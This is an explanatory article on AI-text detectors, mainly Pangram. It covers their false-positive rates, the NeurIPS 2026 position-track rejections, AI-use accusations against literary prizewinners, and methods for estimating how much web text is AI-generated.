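Multiplying the number of papers by the FPR assumes that people wrote all of them. This is nearly right for Vanderbilt, since ChatGPT was available only in the last month of 2022, but less safe for Washington State. If AI wrote a fifth of the 2024 assessments there, people wrote 118,838, and the estimate falls to 1,188 false positives. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the FPR. Vanderbilt's estimate would be 75 at an FPR of 0.1% and 3,000 at 4%.

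Neither estimate shows what share of flags were false, because neither university gives the number of papers flagged. A flag also does not always lead to an accusation, since an instructor may look at the score and do nothing.

Washington State's hearing records are more direct evidence of harm. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI-use cases that reached its hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result came without any supporting evidence. The university put these students through a hearing on evidence that its own rules treated as insufficient, whether or not the detector was right. Davis also reports growing distress among students, who could not see the detector's output before their instructor did.

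### NeurIPS and its 178 rejected papers

The NeurIPS position paper track publishes papers that argue for a view. In 2026 it required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) published its screening method in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*.

Pangram's score for a paper is the percentage of its sections that the detector flags. With sections of 250 to 350 words, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%. A section that long can mix human and AI text, so the chairs ran Pangram again with sections of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, under three rules:

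| Sections flagged | Further condition | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | none | 77 |
| At least 80% | an author had several solo papers, with at least one above this threshold, or another rejected paper | 79 |
| At least 50% | the authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |

These authors normally could not appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% but did not meet a further condition. Their authors could avoid rejection by supplying a version history showing how they had used AI.

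How many false flags should the chairs have expected? The answer depends on which measured rate applies. The table multiplies each rate by all 969 submissions, which again gives a worst case for that rate:

| Source of the false-positive rate | FPR | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno, human abstracts | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| The same test, upper 95% limit | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| Audits cited by NeurIPS | under 0.1% | under 1 |
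| 159 papers from the FAccT conference in 2022, none flagged, upper 95% limit | 1.9% | 18 |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 30 |

Even if 30 of the 178 rejections were due to false flags, 148 would remain, so chance errors cannot explain most of them. Many authors evidently had AI write or rewrite much of their papers. But the table does not establish that the expected number of authors treated unjustly is only 0.2.

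Pangram gave a single verdict on each of the short abstracts. NeurIPS judged position papers, which are long arguments, by the share of small sections flagged. That method gives little protection to an author whose style triggers the detector throughout. The FAccT papers are closer in content to position papers, but the chairs tested them with the longer sections.

The rule on copy-editing causes another difficulty, because an author who had a language model tidy every paragraph may have complied with the policy, but no language model was used on any of the abstracts. To test the effect of such editing, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite 100-word passages from ten of the FAccT papers in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, the true flag rate for any one kind of permitted editing could still be as high as 26%.

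The further conditions are harder to defend than the 90% threshold. An honest author whose style triggers Pangram will declare that they used no AI, and this declaration lowers the threshold for rejecting their paper to 50%. The second rule counts an author's other rejected papers as supporting evidence, although the same style could have caused both flags.

One rejected researcher complained that Pangram was uncalibrated for this purpose. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran the detector on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. Those scores would support the complaint if the chairs had written the papers without AI, but the summary does not establish that.

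### Prizewinning writers under suspicion

Three literary prizes faced accusations of AI use in 2026, and all the accused writers were nonwhite. The first was the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose regional winners the magazine Granta published in May. Readers accused one of them, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of using AI in his story "The Serpent in the Grove." *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, which found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in those of two other writers.

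Nazir denied it and, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*, described writing six or seven drafts with speech-to-text software on his phone. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to put unpublished fiction into a detector because doing so raised problems of consent and ownership, as its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026). Instead, it interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In June, the foundation announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that it was satisfied AI had not written the stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize, but Granta ended the partnership.

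In October, days after Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of his story. The prize investigated for a month and cleared him. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the drafts and timestamps showed 27 hours of work on the story. The prize will now require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). In the third case, the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after an investigation, although he too denied using AI.

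The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 earlier Caine winners as fully human. This test is weak on its own, because with no flags among 25 stories, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%. A Pangram researcher told Scroll.in that no Commonwealth winners from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written either. Five regional winners a year from 2012 to 2024 would add about 65 stories and lower that limit to about 3%. These stories were public, though, so Pangram may have trained on some of them. The near-zero rates in larger tests are better evidence, but few of the writers in those tests resemble the authors who enter these prizes.

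A score close to 100% also looks more conclusive than it is. If the Caine Prize reached the right conclusion, Pangram made the same mistake in nearly every section of one story and in no section of 25 others. Errors that depend on an author's style would produce this pattern, so the later sections add much less evidence than the first.

Kejera considers detectors unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. NPR notes that most studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English writing, and that the best-known evidence of bias predates the tool. But the choice of texts can be unfair even if the detector is not. Suppose critics check every prizewinning story from one region and a tenth of those from another. If the false-positive rate is the same for both regions, honest writers from the first face ten times the risk of a false accusation. Critics also tend to check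 a text because its style already sounds like a chatbot to them. If the detector relies on the same features, its flag does not independently confirm their suspicion.

### What each kind of error costs

A person falsely accused of using AI has to prove that they didn't. Drafts and timestamps can help, but only if the writer kept them, and a student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have few to show. Clearing someone's name does not undo all the harm. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe Pangram and that a shadow will remain over his work.

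The harm from missed AI text is spread over more people. More than 7,800 writers entered the Commonwealth prize, and an AI-written winner would take money and attention from the rest. Honest students lose out when their essays are graded against AI-written ones. NeurIPS argues that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to do the checking that the authors should have done. Readers may also care whether a story's credited author wrote it.

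Desai and colleagues call a false accusation far worse than a missed AI text. The worse it is, the more certain a school must be before penalizing a student. If a wrongful penalty is 20 times as bad as a missed AI essay, a penalty is justified only when the probability that AI wrote the essay is above 20/21, or about 95%. In the first example, the probability after a flag was 91%, which is too low. With a base rate of 10% and a TPR of 90%, flagged essays meet this threshold on average only if the FPR is 0.5% or less. If a wrongful penalty is 99 times as bad, the FPR must be 0.1% or less.

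### Bans, supporting evidence and strict thresholds

Some institutions, including Vanderbilt and Washington State, have banned AI detectors or switched them off. The University of Waterloo did the same, and its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English as its reasons.

A ban removes the detector's false positives, but it does not stop teachers from suspecting students. Davis cites a study in which even experts on AI text had false-positive rates of 4% or more. If teachers did no better, they would wrongly suspect at least 360 of the 9,000 honest essays in the example. Vanderbilt suggests comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing, checking for invented sources and talking to the student. An invented source is useful evidence because anyone can verify that it doesn't exist.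 A change of style is weaker evidence, since students improve and get help.

Faculty at Washington State objected to the ban in the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They pointed out that the university already prohibited accusations based on a detector alone, and that some of them used the detector's score only to decide which essays to read more closely. They expected more work without the detector, particularly in online courses with a lot of writing.

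The second policy treats the flag as one piece of evidence. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* describes the result as "information, not an indictment". Training material from the University of Southern Mississippi says that a flag cannot be the only basis for an integrity decision and that Turnitin's detector is not designed for texts under 300 words. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the ICLR conference decided to use detectors in 2026 only to select papers for human examination, which is much more cautious than the NeurIPS approach.

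The third policy is to act on the detector's score alone, but only above a strict threshold, as NeurIPS did with the 77 highest-scoring papers. The chairs accepted that this would miss some AI text. When they tested the scoring of smaller sections on ten papers written by ChatGPT, three of the papers scored below 90%.

An invented example shows how the second and third policies compare. As before, AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays. The ordinary threshold gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the strict one gives 60% and 0.1%. A further check, such as an interview about the essay and its drafts, confirms 80% of the flagged AI essays and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged human ones:

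| Policy | AI essays penalised | Honest students flagged | Honest students penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold, flag alone | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary threshold, then a check | 720 | 90 | 4 or 5 |
| Strict threshold, flag alone | 600 | 9 | 9 |
| Strict threshold, then a check | 480 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

The check works only if the interviewer can reject the detector's result. If the flag influences interviewers so much that they wrongly confirm half of the honest cases, the ordinary threshold leads to 45 wrongful penalties instead of four or five. Hiding the detector's score from whoever judges the interview would help. A second detector is a poor substitute for the interview unless its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

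Combining a strict threshold with an independent check is the most defensible way to use a detector for individual penalties, even though it misses more than half of the AI essays in this example. A ban makes more sense for a school that cannot measure its false-positive rate or stop staff from relying on the flag alone. Washington State had a rule against relying on the flag alone, and a third of its hearing cases still failed for lack of other evidence.

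### Estimating the share of AI text in a population

A detector that is too unreliable for judging individuals can still measure how common AI text is. The share of texts it flags, f, consists of correct and false flags:

f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with a 5% FPR, the detector flagged 900 AI essays and 450 human ones, so f is 13.5%. The formula gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%, which is the true share of AI essays. A third of the flags were wrong, but the estimate doesn't require knowing which ones.

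The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the true FPR were 8%, the same 13.5% flag rate would mean that AI wrote 6.7% of the essays. If the TPR had dropped to 60% because students had switched to a newer model, the AI-written share would be 15.5%. If a detector with a supposed 5% FPR flags only 3% of the texts, the estimate is negative, which suggests that the FPR was measured on a different kind of writing. Collecting more essays reduces random variation but does not correct a wrong error rate.

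Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to the web in October 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on those with English text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then.

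To measure false positives, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. They had set the thresholds for a 1% FPR on benchmark texts, but on these pages the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. To check that these flags were errors, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

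A simplified calculation shows why the correction matters. It assumes that the open model catches 72.5% of AI pages, its approximate rate on fully AI-generated English benchmark texts:

| | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| Estimated share of AI pages, August 2026 | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| Share the detector would flag | 27% | 37% |
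| Flags that would be correct | 89% | 39% |

AI text is more common on the English pages, but the raw flags would make it look much more common on the bilingual ones. An accusation against the owner of a flagged bilingual page would be wrong more than half the time.

Visokay and colleagues estimated separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths and types of website, and let these rates change after 2021. They also combined the two detectors, which is valid only if the detectors' errors are unrelated. This assumption held up well on human-written pages: both detectors flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million older English-language pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But the detectors tended to miss the same AI-written pages, which makes the estimate somewhat too low.

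The true-positive rate outside English is the weakest part of the estimate. The open model caught only 36% of the AI texts in a multilingual benchmark, which covered few of the languages in the sample and used models from 2023. The estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text could therefore have a wider margin of error than its interval of 15.4% to 18.4%.

A college could use the same method on essays with the names removed. If it measured both error rates on suitable texts, it could find out, without accusing any student, whether a new kind of assignment had reduced AI use.
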